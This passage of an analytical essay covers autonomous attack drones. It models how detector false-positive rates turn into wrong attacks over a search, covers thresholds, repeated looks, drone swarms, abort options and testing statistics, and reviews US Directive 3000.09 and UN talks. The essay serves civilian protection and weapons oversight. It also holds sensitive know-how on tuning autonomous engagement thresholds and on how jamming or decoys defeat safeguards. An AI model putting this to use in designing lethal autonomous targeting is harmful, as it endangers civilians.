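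Xia and Bouganis point out that developers can choose the relative costs of different errors but can't control, and usually know little about, how many unfamiliar objects will appear. A commander, a drone manufacturer and farmers below the flight path would probably disagree about those costs and choose different values of C, and labelled pictures can't be used to determine which value is right.

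If the guidance software attacks everything the detector reports, the score threshold determines how much weight a wrong attack gets relative to a correct one, even if the developer never considers this. Leaving the threshold at 0.5 gives the harm of a wrong attack the same weight as the benefit of a correct one. A threshold of 0.25, which He and colleagues used when counting false reports, gives the harm only a third as much weight as the benefit.

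## How small error rates add up over a search

A searching drone applies its score threshold separately to every object it passes, so the chance of at least one error grows as the search goes on. Suppose a detector reports 5% of unfamiliar objects as targets. Its chance of passing 14 of them without an error is 0.95 to the power of 14, or 49%. A drone that attacks whatever the detector reports would therefore have a 51% chance of attacking at least one of those 14 objects. A long search over farmland may take it past hundreds.

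### A weapon with one shot

The US Air Force faced this problem with wide-area search munitions, small flying weapons that look for their own targets. The first was the Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS). According to *Scaling up wide-area-search-munition teams* (2009), it flew a programmed pattern until it found a target or ran out of fuel, using a laser radar with recognition software and a small jet engine that ran for up to 30 minutes. The Federation of American Scientists gives its search area as 33 square nautical miles, or about 113 square kilometres. The programme was later cancelled, according to Military Periscope's *Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS)*.

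Such a weapon destroys itself in its first attack, so a false report also ends the search. In *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, Jacques (2002) calculated how this affects the chance of success. His simplest case has one target, equally likely to be anywhere in the area, and a weapon that covers the area once.

Let m be the number of false target reports the drone would make, on average, if it searched the whole area without attacking. After it has searched a share x of the area, the expected number is mx. If false reports occur at random and independently, the number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance that there have been none so far is e^(−mx). The target lies in the next small strip, of width dx, with probability dx, and the drone recognises it with probability r, the detector's recall. Adding up all the strips gives

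P(true attack) = r ∫₀¹ e^(−mx) dx = r(1 − e^(−m)) / m

The drone attacks nothing only if it misses the target and makes no false report anywhere:

P(no attack) = (1 − r)e^(−m)

All other flights end in a wrong attack. *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions* (Kish, Jacques and Pachter, 2005) gives the same result. When m is large, e^(−m) is almost zero and the chance of a true attack is about r/m. If ten false reports are spread over the area, the drone has only about a one in ten chance of reaching the target before any of them.

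Rosario (2007), in *Optimal Sensor Threshold Control and the Weapon Operating Characteristic*, reports two checks on this theory. A detailed flight simulation agreed closely with the calculated probabilities, and a remote-controlled car that searched for coloured shapes with a camera reproduced them. Both support the arithmetic, but they don't show what error rate a detector would have on tractors.

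### Two hundred objects

Suppose the drone's search area contains an average of 200 unfamiliar objects and one target. An error rate of 5% gives an m of 10. A filter that removes 90% of the errors but also rejects 5% of the real targets lowers recall from 0.80 to 0.76. The last row of the table assumes a much better filter, which leaves an error rate of 0.05% at the same recall.

| Error rate per object | m | Recall | True attack | No attack | Wrong attack |
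|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 0.80 | 8% | 0% | 92% |
| 0.5% | 1 | 0.76 | 48% | 9% | 43% |
| 0.05% | 0.1 | 0.76 | 72% | 22% | 6% |

A filter that removes nine errors in ten only roughly halves the share of flights that end in a wrong attack. Without the filter, the drone had about ten chances to make a false report but could act on only one. Removing nine of the ten still often leaves one to act on.

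When m is small, the chance of a wrong attack falls almost in proportion to the number of errors. At a recall of 0.76, it is about 0.62m. To keep it to 1%, the detector would have to report no more than about one in 12,400 unfamiliar objects as a target. Verifying even the 0.05% rate in the table, or one in 2,000, would take thousands of test objects.

The starting rate of 5% is also optimistic for lookalikes, for which Montoya and colleagues measured error rates of up to 45%. If all 200 objects were lookalikes with a 45% error rate, m would be 90, and it would still be 9 after a filter removed 90% of the errors.

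### Density and the number of targets

The result depends only on the error rate multiplied by the number of objects, so a detector with a tenth of the error rate gives the same result if the drone flies over ten times as many objects. The next table gives the share of flights that end in a wrong attack for the same three detectors.

| Unfamiliar objects in the area | 5% error rate | 0.5% error rate | 0.05% error rate |
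|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 42% | 6% | 0.6% |
| 200 | 92% | 43% | 6% |
| 2,000 | 99% | 92% | 43% |

The search-munition studies usually state the error rate per square kilometre. This rate depends on how many confusing objects an area contains and how often the software misidentifies them, so it varies with the place as well as the weapon. Jacques notes that it would be much lower for a weapon seeking a missile launcher in a desert than for one seeking a command van near a highway intersection. He calls it the most critical factor in the success of these weapons. For a search of 50 square kilometres, he found that success starts to fall rapidly once the rate exceeds 0.01 per square kilometre.

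At a rate of one false attack per 100 square kilometres, the search area of LOCAAS gives an m of 1.1. With a recall of 0.8, about 46% of flights would end in a wrong attack. Novak and colleagues measured three false alarms in 30 square kilometres for their radar software. At that rate, the same search would give an m of 11, and about 93% of flights would end in a wrong attack.

Where a drone flies can matter as much as its detector, so an average density of unfamiliar objects can also mislead. Suppose half of a drone's search areas contain 400 unfamiliar objects each and the other half contain none, for an average of 200. With a 5% error rate and a recall of 0.8, the drone would make a wrong attack on 96% of flights over the crowded areas and on none over the empty ones, or 48% overall. If every area contained 200 unfamiliar objects, the overall rate would be 92%.

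More targets also help, because the drone is more likely to reach one before it makes an error. If t is the expected number of true reports over the whole search, and the targets are also scattered at random, the formula becomes

P(true attack) = t / (t + m) × (1 − e^(−(t + m)))

With an average of ten targets among the 200 objects, the detector with a 5% error rate makes a wrong attack on 56% of flights instead of 92%. That share falls to 12% with an error rate of 0.5%, and to 1.3% with 0.05%. A drone sent against a military column therefore has a much easier task than one looking for a single vehicle, and its success rate against the column is a poor predictor of success against the single vehicle.

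### Setting the threshold for a whole flight

A stricter threshold lowers both m and r. Kish and colleagues calculated the best compromise for a fairly good sensor, whose error rate per object is r / (100 − 99r). At a recall of 0.5, the error rate is 1%.

They placed one target among an average of 25 false ones. The threshold that produced the most true attacks had a recall of 0.72 and an error rate of 2.5%. It led to a true attack on 53.5% of flights and a wrong one on 31.8%. When they limited wrong attacks to 20% of flights, recall fell to 0.56 and the error rate to 1.3%, but true attacks fell only to 48.3% of flights. Per 100 flights, the stricter setting avoided about 12 wrong attacks and lost about five true ones. Most of those flights ended without an attack instead.

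The same sensor does much worse among 200 false targets. By the same formulas, the threshold that gives the most true attacks has a recall of about 0.43. At that threshold, only 22% of flights end in a true attack and 65% end in a wrong one, even though the error rate per object has fallen to 0.75%.

Kish and colleagues also let the threshold change during the flight. The best schedule starts strict, because an early false report ends the search with most of it still to do, and loosens towards the end, when little of the search remains. They call the final stage "go for broke". In Rosario's version, the weapon attacks anything it sees during this stage. With 25 expected false targets, the stage covers only the last 0.04% of the search, but with 0.5 expected, it covers the last 2%.

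This follows from the goal of maximising true attacks. Without a limit on wrong attacks, an unused weapon and a destroyed tractor count as equal failures. With a strict limit, the best threshold stays almost constant during the flight. In the example, changing the threshold during the flight improved the chance of a true attack by at most 3.4%. A fixed threshold therefore gives up little and avoids making the drone least careful when it is about to run out of time.

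All these settings depend on an estimate of how many false targets the area contains. Rosario advises overestimating that number. If there are fewer false targets than estimated, the chance of a wrong attack stays below the chosen limit, but the drone misses some real targets.

### Looking more than once

The drone's camera takes many pictures of each object, so developers can require the same identification in several pictures before an attack. If errors were independent from one picture to the next, a 5% error rate would fall to 0.25% with two pictures and 0.0125% with three.

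But a harvester keeps its tracks and unloading tube from one frame to the next, so a detector that mistakes it for a target once is likely to do so again. Suppose 8 of the 200 objects are close lookalikes, and the detector reports these as targets in 95% of looks and the other 192 in 1.25%. A single look still gives ten false reports on average. The table compares this case with independent errors, assuming recall stays at 0.8.

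| Looks that must agree | m, independent errors | Wrong attack | m, eight lookalikes | Wrong attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 92% | 10 | 92% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 25% | 7.25 | 89% |
| 3 | 0.025 | 1.5% | 6.86 | 88% |

Repeated looks almost eliminate errors on the 192 ordinary objects but barely reduce errors on the eight lookalikes. Requiring the looks to agree can also lower recall. If the detector missed real targets independently in each look, requiring agreement across three looks would reduce recall from 0.8 to 0.51.

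Software that combines frames as if they were independent can report a much higher probability than the evidence supports. Suppose there is one tank for every 200 other objects, and each frame is four times as likely to be seen if the object is a tank as if it is something else. One frame raises the probability of a tank to about 2%. Ten frames, which take a third of a second to record at 30 frames per second, multiply the odds by 4¹⁰, about a million, if they are treated as independent. That raises the probability to 99.98%. If the ten frames are nearly identical, the correct probability is still about 2%.

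Velez, Hemann and colleagues (2012), in *Modelling Observation Correlations for Active Exploration and Robust Object Detection*, point out that a stationary camera facing an unchanging scene should give almost no new information after a handful of pictures. A standard formula shows why. If the scores from n frames all have a correlation ρ with one another, averaging them reduces random error as much as averaging

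n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent scores. With a ρ of 0.9, ten frames are worth 1.1 independent looks, and no number of frames is worth more than 1.11.

A new viewpoint is more useful than another frame from the same position. Velez and colleagues built a robot that learned how its detector's errors depended on position, then weighed the extra travel of a detour against the chance that a better view would correct a mistake. This improved its detection of doors and signs in simulations and in real buildings.

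Teacy, Julier and colleagues (2015), in *Observation Modelling for Vision-Based Target Search by Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, applied a similar idea to a small drone searching for people. They collected about 10,000 pictures over peatland, rough pasture and rocky coast, from heights of 1 to 40 metres. Their model assumes that two scores for the same patch of ground become less alike as the distance d between the camera positions grows. Along one direction, the shared part of the scores has a correlation of

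ρ = exp(−d² / 2ℓ²)

where ℓ is a distance fitted to the data. If ℓ were 10 metres, views 4 metres apart would have a correlation of 0.92, and views 30 metres apart a correlation of only 0.01. Using this model to combine pictures and choose the drone's path reduced the mean squared error of its detections by up to 66% compared with earlier methods, in real and simulated searches.

The result is good evidence against treating frames as independent, but the model would not fully protect a harmless object that looks like a target. It lets the correlation between views fall to almost zero when the viewpoints are far apart, so it would count views of a harvester from opposite sides as nearly independent evidence. A detector that has never learned to tell a harvester from a tank may make the same error from both sides. An attack drone's final approach gives the detector even less varied views, because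 flying straight at an object adds detail but mostly shows the same side.

### Many drones, one detector

If ten drones divide the area among themselves, with 200 objects and a 5% error rate, each drone passes about 20 objects and has an m of 1. The chance of attacking the target rises from 8% with one drone to 51% with ten. But the nine drones with no target in their strips each have a 63% chance of attacking something else, and the group makes 6.1 wrong attacks on average. With an error rate of 0.05% and a recall of 0.76, the group has a 76% chance of attacking the target and makes about 0.1 wrong attacks on average.

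Jacques explains that if the drones all search the whole area instead, their flights are not independent attempts, because the objects stay where they are. Ten independent attempts with an 8% chance each would give a 57% chance that at least one drone attacks the target, but that calculation in effect rearranges the objects for every flight.

Suppose ten identical drones follow the same route one after another, and their detector always makes the same decision about the same object. If the first drone mistakes a tractor for a target and attacks it, and the tractor still looks like a target afterward, the other nine will attack it too. Sending ten drones then leaves the chance of attacking the real target at 8%. If the attack changes the tractor enough for the detector to ignore it, the next drone flies on to the next object that the detector gets wrong.

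Sending drones along different routes reduces the problem. Two drones that start from opposite ends meet the objects in opposite orders, so one may reach the target before it meets the object that stops the other. In one of Jacques's simulations, two weapons had a 20% chance of destroying the target when they followed the same path and a 26% chance when they flew opposing paths.

A second drone can also confirm the first one's report before either attacks. In the same simulation, with 0.05 false attacks per square kilometre, confirmation raised the chance of success on a shared path from 20% to 49%. At a tenth of that rate, it lowered the chance from 72% to 70%, because both drones had to recognise the real target. *Investigation of Cooperative Behavior in Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions* (Dunkel, 2002) found a similar pattern in simulations of larger groups. Confirmation reduced the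 number of targets destroyed when there were fewer than 0.005 false attacks per square kilometre, and increased it at higher rates.

The benefit in Jacques's simulation depends on the two weapons making independent errors. He also calculated what happens when some types of object are more confusing than others. If type i makes up a share s_i of the objects and the detector reports it as a target with probability p_i, the chance that a second weapon repeats the first one's error is

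Σ s_i p_i² / Σ s_i p_i

In his example, the error rate is 5% for 60% of the objects, 10% for another 10%, and 20% for the remaining 30%. The average is 10%, but if one weapon misclassifies an object, the chance that a second weapon does too is 14.5%, because that object is more likely to belong to a confusing type.

Drones that share a detector could have far more errors in common. In the earlier example with eight lookalikes, the average error rate is 5%, but the formula gives a 72.5% chance that a second drone repeats the first one's error. This assumes that the two drones err independently on any particular lookalike. If both see it from the same side in the same light, the chance could be close to 100%.

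Jacques recommends sending munitions along offset paths and from different directions, which would help with an excavator that resembles a tank only from the front, but not with an object that the detector misidentifies from every side. If a thousand drones carry that detector, each one that reaches such an object is likely to make the same mistake, and a second drone sent to check is likely to confirm it.

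## Running the check on board and what the drone does after it declines

A drone flying at 25 metres a second covers 5 metres in 200 milliseconds. Any extra check on an object it is about to attack has to finish while the drone can still turn away. The check also uses memory and power on a computer that already runs the detector and often the navigation software. If the drone declines to attack, it has to do something else with whatever battery and radio link it has left.

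### What each safeguard costs

Retraining the detector on labelled non-targets adds no computation in flight, and computing a score from the logits adds very little. With three classes, the energy score takes three exponentials and a logarithm per box, while even a small detector does billions of multiplications per image.

Feature scores need slightly more memory and computation. With 256 features per box, the Mahalanobis distance needs a table of 256 × 256 = 65,536 numbers, or about 0.26 MB at 4 bytes each. A nearest-neighbour score that stores 50,000 training examples needs 51 MB and 12.8 million multiplications per box. A computer that does 100 billion multiplications a second can check ten boxes with the nearest-neighbour score in about a millisecond.

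Running more networks takes much more computing time. The table is based on an assumed 20 milliseconds per picture for the ordinary detector and one second for a large checking model. The figures for YOLO-World and Grounding DINO come from the speeds that Tsourveloudis reported, and a Jetson would probably run these two open-vocabulary models more slowly. The rest are calculations. A developer would have to time each method on the drone's own computer.

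| Safeguard | Extra delay | Distance flown at 25 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining with non-targets | None | None |
| Score from the logits | Under 0.1 ms | Under 1 cm |
| Nearest-neighbour distance, ten boxes | About 1 ms | 3 cm |
| YOLO-World as a second detector | 19 ms | 0.5 m |
| Five networks in turn instead of one | 80 ms | 2 m |
| Grounding DINO as a second detector | 333 ms | 8 m |
| Large checking model | 1,000 ms | 25 m |

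A second model needs to run only when the detector reports a target, so its delay matters far more than its average load. In the earlier example of a search past 200 unfamiliar objects with a 5% error rate, the detector would report a target about ten times, and even a one-second check would use only about ten seconds of computing in the whole flight.

Memory is a tighter limit. A checking model with 800 million weights takes up 1.6 GB at 2 bytes per weight, and the smallest Jetson Orin modules have 4 GB in total. Engineers can halve the model's size by storing each weight in one byte, but this can shift the scores, so they then have to choose the thresholds again.

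Power is less of a problem on a drone that flies. If the motors draw 300 watts for 30 minutes, using another 10 watts for computing would shorten the flight by about a minute. Price may matter more, because a larger computer adds to the cost of every drone. A manufacturer can save money by leaving out the checking model, and the drone will still find targets in a demonstration.

Several checks in a row also reject more real targets. If each of three checks rejects 5% of them, together they reject between 5% and 15%, depending on how often they reject the same ones.

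### The last moment to decline

As a drone approaches an object, the image becomes more detailed, but the drone has less time to turn away. With the camera in the earlier example, a tank a kilometre away is 4 pixels long, and a drone flying at 25 metres a second would take 40 seconds to reach it. At 100 metres, the tank is 39 pixels long and the drone has 4 seconds left.

Some of that time goes on the turn itself. A drone that can accelerate sideways at 10 metres per second squared, about as strongly as gravity, moves 20 metres to the side in 2 seconds, and by then it has flown about 50 metres forward. If 20 metres is enough to miss the object safely, the last picture that can still change the decision is the one taken at

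distance = speed × (time for the check + time for the turn)

| Time for the check | Distance of the last useful picture | Length of the tank in it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 s | 51 m | 77 pixels |
| 0.2 s | 55 m | 71 pixels |
| 1 s | 75 m | 52 pixels |
| 10 s | 300 m | 13 pixels |

A slow check therefore has to work from a worse picture. The tank in the one-second model's image is two-thirds as long as in the fastest check's image, so the model has to be better at recognising objects just to perform as well. For an operator who needs ten seconds to answer, the tank is 13 pixels long, and at that size a tractor may be hard to tell from a tank.

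The drone can avoid this trade by not flying straight at the object while it waits. A quadcopter can hover, and a fixed-wing drone can circle. At 25 metres a second, half a circle with a radius of 100 metres takes about 13 seconds and brings the other side of the object into view. Waiting this way uses battery, sacrifices surprise and keeps the drone within range of anyone shooting at it for longer.

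A drone whose warhead explodes only on a final command can decline even later, by hitting the object without exploding. That would spare most of the people nearby, though a 5-kilogram drone flying at 25 metres a second can still injure or kill someone.

### What can follow a refusal

| Action | Radio link | Battery | What the design needs | Under jamming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep searching | Not needed | Enough for the rest of the search | A record of declined objects | Works, but position errors can spoil the record |
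| Ask an operator | Needed | Enough to wait for an answer | A way to send pictures, and a rule for silence | Fails |
| Loiter | Needed only to receive an answer | Several minutes in reserve | Hovering or circling without a pilot | Works until the battery runs low |
| Return | Not needed | About half the flight | A safe landing with a warhead on board | Works if the drone can navigate without satellites |
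| End the flight harmlessly | Not needed | A small reserve | Empty ground and a warhead that can be made safe | Works if the drone knows where it is |

Continuing the search seems the simplest choice, but the drone may meet the same object again. If the detector accepts a harvester as a target in 5% of independent looks, there is a 40% chance that it will do so at least once in ten passes. The software can store the position of each declined object and require stronger evidence there. When satellite navigation fails, though, the stored positions may be wrong by more than the distance between two vehicles.

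Asking an operator requires a link with enough bandwidth to send a picture quickly. A 50-kilobyte picture takes 4 seconds to send at 100 kilobits a second, during which the drone flies 100 metres. Sending only the part of the picture that contains the object is faster, but the operator then can't see whether the object is in a farmyard or a military column. Developers also have to decide what the drone does if no answer comes. If it is set to attack after ten seconds without an answer, jamming the link will make it attack every object it had declined to engage.

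Requiring a drone to be able to return roughly halves its reach. One that can fly for 30 minutes at 25 metres a second reaches 45 kilometres on a one-way trip, but only about 22 if it has to come back. When a drone does return, its crew has to handle a warhead that may be armed.

A drone can end its flight harmlessly only in a place without people, and the detectors described earlier are poor at confirming that a place is empty. Developers could instead choose such places on a map before take-off. An unexploded drone remains dangerous to whoever finds it and useful to the other side. According to Meduza, some of the Russian AI drones sent against Zaporizhzhia failed to explode and stayed largely intact. An army that wants to protect its software therefore has a reason to make the drone explode somewhere, regardless of what it has recognised.

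Each of these actions is possible only if someone designed it into the drone before launch. The Zaporizhzhia drones had no antennas, so they could not contact an operator.

### What an operator's confirmation adds

Some drones that could attack by themselves still wait for a person's approval. Anduril, an American weapons company, makes the Altius drones, which can recognise and track targets on their own. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* cites a 2023 interview in which Anduril's chief executive said that an operator still makes the final decision to engage or abort. As with the Azov unit's rule for its Hornets, the safeguard against the weapon acting alone is largely procedural.

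Other weapons need the operator's choice but not a continuous link. Earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 could pursue a selected target after losing contact. In Operation Spiderweb, a Ukrainian attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators selected the targets on their screens, and the drones could adjust their flight after losing the signal. Such a drone keeps pursuing the target a person has already chosen, so jamming does not make it decline. Requiring the operator's choice prevents the drone from choosing a tractor by itself, but if the tracking software slips from a truck to the tractor beside it after the link fails, nobody can correct the mistake.

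Confirmation is also a weaker safeguard when the operator has little time. An operator with three seconds, a small picture and a label reading "tank, 0.94" will mostly be confirming the label. Witnesses told the US Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions, partly because AI leaves people less time to intervene, according to Army Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). The second Patriot shoot-down of 2003 had already shown how approval can become a formality.

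Outdated information can mislead a careful operator too. On the first day of the US war with Iran in 2026, a Tomahawk cruise missile struck an elementary school in the town of Minab and killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the building was inside a Revolutionary Guard compound until it was walled off between 2013 and 2016. A Ukrainian drone developer saw the strike as an example of a familiar danger in semi-autonomous warfare. The weapon was not a small drone with a target detector, and AI's role in the strike is unclear. But an unfamiliarity score or a clear picture of the building would not necessarily show that its use had changed.

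### Why a one-way drone invites a lower threshold

If a drone will be lost whether it attacks or not, its price should not affect the choice, even though a commander may feel that declining wastes it. Chow's rule then sets the threshold for attacking at C / (B + C), for a benefit B and a harm C. If the drone can come home after declining, attacking also costs its price, K, and the threshold rises to (C + K) / (B + C). With B at twice the price of the drone and C at 18 times, the threshold is 0.90 for the drone that can't return and 0.95 for the one that can.

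A drone's inability to return justifies lowering the confidence threshold by that amount and no more. Lowering it to 0.7 because the battery is nearly empty counts the drone's price as a cost of declining, although the drone would be lost even if it attacked. This mistake is easy to make near the end of a flight, when the choice seems to be between a possible hit and a certain loss.

Feedback from the front also encourages a looser threshold. If a drone has no radio link, the unit that launched it often can't tell whether it declined, attacked a tractor or was shot down, but it can count confirmed hits. In the example from Kish and colleagues, the looser threshold added more wrong attacks than correct ones, yet a unit that saw only the hits would conclude that the looser threshold was better.

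Official pressure to move fast may add to this. *SECDEF Signs Drone Dominance Directive*, posted by Graves, reproduces a directive on drones in which US defence secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "our major risk is risk-avoidance". He was complaining about slow adoption of technology, but an officer choosing a threshold could easily apply the remark to detectors that decline too often.

### What the US directive requires

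The main US policy on such weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The latest public version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It does not ban weapons that choose their own targets, but it requires senior officials to approve most of them before development and again before use. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this requirement in cases of urgent military need.

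The directive comes close to requiring an option to decline. A weapon must complete its engagements within limits on time, area and other conditions that match what its commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must terminate the engagement or get more input from an operator before continuing. If jamming has cut the link, it can only terminate. The directive does not specify whether the weapon should then return, crash or keep searching.

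This rule protects a harvester only if the weapon can detect that something is wrong. If the detector gives the harvester a tank score of 0.94, it produces no sign that the engagement has departed from the commander's intentions, so nothing triggers the software to terminate the engagement. The directive sets no threshold or maximum error rate for recognition, but it does require reviewers to verify, before development begins, that the weapon's design and planned use account for risks to non-targets.

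The directive's definition of failure leaves room for judgement. Causes of failure include jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield, and a new kind of farm machine could count as the last of these. Minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, not achieving the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". A drone that rejected 70% of real targets to avoid lookalikes, as one aircraft classifier did, would probably not meet that standard.

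The directive also affects whether a drone that works from a class list needs senior review. A weapon counts as semi-autonomous, and is exempt from that review, if it engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is such a group, but a general class of target or a particular model of tank is not. A drone told to attack any T72 it finds is therefore an autonomous weapon under this policy, however accurate its detector is. An approved weapon also needs a new review if its target types or surroundings change enough to fall outside the approval, for example if an army moves a drone approved for desert fighting to farmland.

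Just Security interprets current US policy as not authorising fully autonomous offensive weapons, though the Pentagon has never stated this directly. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has said little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons. Outsiders can therefore read the rule about terminating engagements but can't see what any drone does to comply with it.

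The text may soon change, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline passed in early September, but no revised version appears to have been published by early December 2026. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI but also for "controllable" systems, which it defines as those whose operation and outcomes can be monitored and corrected as needed. Operators cannot monitor or correct a drone without a radio link once it is in the air.

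### Limits on area, time and target type

A commander can also reduce wrong attacks without improving recognition by restricting where, when and against what a drone may act. Governments have discussed such limits for years in a United Nations group of experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In its 2023 report, the group agreed by consensus that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target a weapon can engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation.

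The members have not agreed on how to turn this into rules. Delegations disagreed sharply about the draft text at the session that ended on 6 March 2026, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). Several states wanted binding language requiring "context-appropriate human judgment and control". The United States has long preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that Scharre (2023), an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, calls a centrepiece of its position in the talks. Neither phrase sets a numerical limit on area or time. The group was working towards recommendations for a review conference in November 2026.

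An area limit works even on objects that no detector has learned to reject. It keeps the drone away from cows and close lookalikes equally well, whereas an unfamiliarity score works best on cows. But the limit does not protect a farmer inside the area, and it is useful to the commander only if the target is also inside.

The area a drone must search grows with time, because targets move. Just Security gives the example of a swarm sent against a tank formation that reconnaissance had detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. At 30 kilometres an hour, a tank covers 10 kilometres in 20 minutes, so the tanks could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres. If the drones keep to the original location, they may find nothing. If they search the whole circle, they must again recognise a general class of target, and they will pass many more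 tractors that they could mistake for tanks.

Area limits also depend on navigation. If a drone's estimated position drifts by 1% of the distance flown, it may be off by 300 metres after 30 kilometres. To be sure of staying inside a permitted square 2 kilometres wide, the drone would have to keep 300 metres away from every edge, which leaves about half the area to operate in.

Limits on target type can be the strongest of the three if the target has a property that civilian objects lack. The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, looks for radar transmitters. A tractor emits no radar signals, so the Harpy can ignore it without recognising it, although some civilian sites, such as airports, do have radars. Drones that hunt other drones have a similar advantage, because few things in the sky resemble a Shahed. "Military truck" is a much weaker limit, because a military truck may differ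 from a civilian one only in its paint or load, and the drone again needs a detector that can pick up the difference.

Limits and refusal therefore work best together. Limits on area and target type reduce the number of lookalikes the drone meets, and the onboard check deals with those that remain. A time limit, though, needs the same abort design as a refusal, because a drone whose permission has expired still has to come down somewhere.

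### Errors that an opponent provokes

An opponent may try to make a drone decline to engage or attack the wrong thing. In *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks*, Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues (2023) studied both kinds of attack on small photographs. They made calculated changes to the pixels that raised the familiarity scores of unfamiliar objects and lowered those of familiar ones. Doing both almost completely reversed the ranking that the check relies on. However, they had full access to the network and altered the digital pictures directly. An opponent in the field would normally have to change the objects instead, which is harder. The study therefore shows that the scores are fragile, but not how often anyone could exploit this against a drone.

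The enemy has a reason to cause wrong refusals, because they protect its vehicles. Russian crews made a simple attempt at this by painting stripes on their trucks. Jamming may be even simpler if the drone declines whenever it loses its link. The safest default for civilians then gives the enemy an easy defence, and the drone's users have a strong reason to switch that default off. One compromise is to let the drone continue only against a target that an operator has already selected. A jammer can't save that target, and the drone still isn't allowed to pick a new one.

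Wrong acceptances can waste drones on decoys and also cause political damage. In a June 2026 letter about the revision of Directive 3000.09, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that adversaries might deliberately trigger incidents by manipulating systems that the Pentagon had fielded hastily. They might do this because a host country could respond by restricting American bases or overflights. An adversary with that aim would want the drone to attack a bus rather than a decoy.

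Paint and decoys do not affect an area limit, but false satellite signals could make the drone's navigation system place the drone inside the permitted area when it is over a neighboring village.

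## What testing can and cannot show

In the earlier example of a search past 200 unfamiliar objects, a detector that reported only 0.05% of them as targets still caused a wrong attack on 6% of flights. Showing that a detector is that good requires testing it on thousands of different objects, and the result applies only to objects like those in the test.

### The rule of three

Suppose testers show a detector n unfamiliar objects and it reports none of them as a target. Its error rate p may still be above zero, because a detector that rarely errs can get through a short test by luck. The chance of passing n independent trials without an error is

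(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

The chance of seeing no errors in a test of n objects, when the true error rate is p, falls to 5% when np is about 3. If the true rate were above 3/n, the test would have produced at least one error more than 95% of the time. Under the rule of three, statisticians therefore take 3/n as the upper limit on the rate, with 95% confidence. A test with no errors on 100 objects supports a limit of 3%, and one on 1,000 objects supports 0.3%. A limit of 0.05% requires a test of 3 / 0.0005 = 6,000 objects with no errors.

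If the detector makes one error, the limit rises to about 4.7/n and the test needs 9,500 objects. With two errors, it needs 12,600. Keeping wrong attacks to 1% of flights in the same search required an error rate of one in 12,400, and testing that would take about 37,000 objects without an error.

A detector that meets the standard can easily fail the test. If its true error rate is exactly 0.05%, it has only a 5% chance of getting through 6,000 objects without an error. For an 80% chance, its true error rate would have to be about one in 27,000, 13 times lower than the rate the test certifies.

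### Frames and objects

Filming 20 tractors for ten seconds each at 30 frames a second produces 6,000 frames, but those frames are not 6,000 independent trials.

Suppose the detector mistakes one tractor in 20 for a tank in every frame where that tractor appears. The chance that a random sample of 20 tractors contains none that it misidentifies is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. If the sample contains none, all 6,000 frames are free of errors, and a tester who counts frames concludes that the error rate is at most 0.05%, when it is actually 5%. Counting tractors instead gives an upper limit of 14%, which is consistent with the true rate.

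Frames of one tractor may differ enough to count as somewhat more than one trial. If the detector's errors have a correlation of only 0.1 between frames, 300 frames of a tractor count as about ten independent trials. All 6,000 frames then count as about 194 trials and support a limit of roughly 1.5%. But the extra trials all come from the same 20 tractors, so they don't show how the detector would perform on another one.

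Whether objects count as separate trials depends on the claim being tested. Twenty tractors of one model, photographed on 20 farms, provide 20 trials of how the detector responds to that model, but something closer to one trial of how it responds to farm machines in general. The MSTAR tests have this weakness because they used only one vehicle per confuser.

### Objects outside the sample

The rule of three assumes that testers sample at random from everything the drone will meet. They don't need to list those objects in advance. If they photograph whatever stands at 6,000 random points in a district, home-made trailers will appear in the sample about as often as the drone would come across them.

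Even a random sample can't include objects that aren't there yet. A test in May misses the harvesters that come out in July, and no test includes a vehicle that enters service next year. An opponent can also study captured drones and build a decoy specifically to fool the detector. The average error rate on randomly drawn objects puts no limit on how often the decoy will work.

A test can miss rare objects even when conditions in the field match those in the test. If one encounter in 10,000 is with an ambulance, a test of 6,000 encounters has a 55% chance of containing none. A detector that reported every ambulance as a target could still meet an overall error limit of 0.05%. A commander who wants to verify that limit for ambulances alone needs a test with 6,000 ambulance encounters.

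Engineers usually test a weapon at selected conditions instead of random ones, and assume that it behaves similarly in between. The Department of Defense (2025) warns against relying on this assumption in its guidebook on testing AI during development. An aircraft's behaviour changes abruptly near the speed of sound, but testers can use physics to predict where the change will occur. They have no such theory for most machine learning, and failures may be scattered through the normal range of use. A detector that rejects a tractor from 100 and 300 metres might accept it from 200. The department therefore recommends measuring average performance separately from the worst case, and searching for the worst case by using each test result to choose the next test. Such a search can find failures that a random sample would miss, but if it finds none, testers still don't know the error rate.

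### Held-out types and recorded flights

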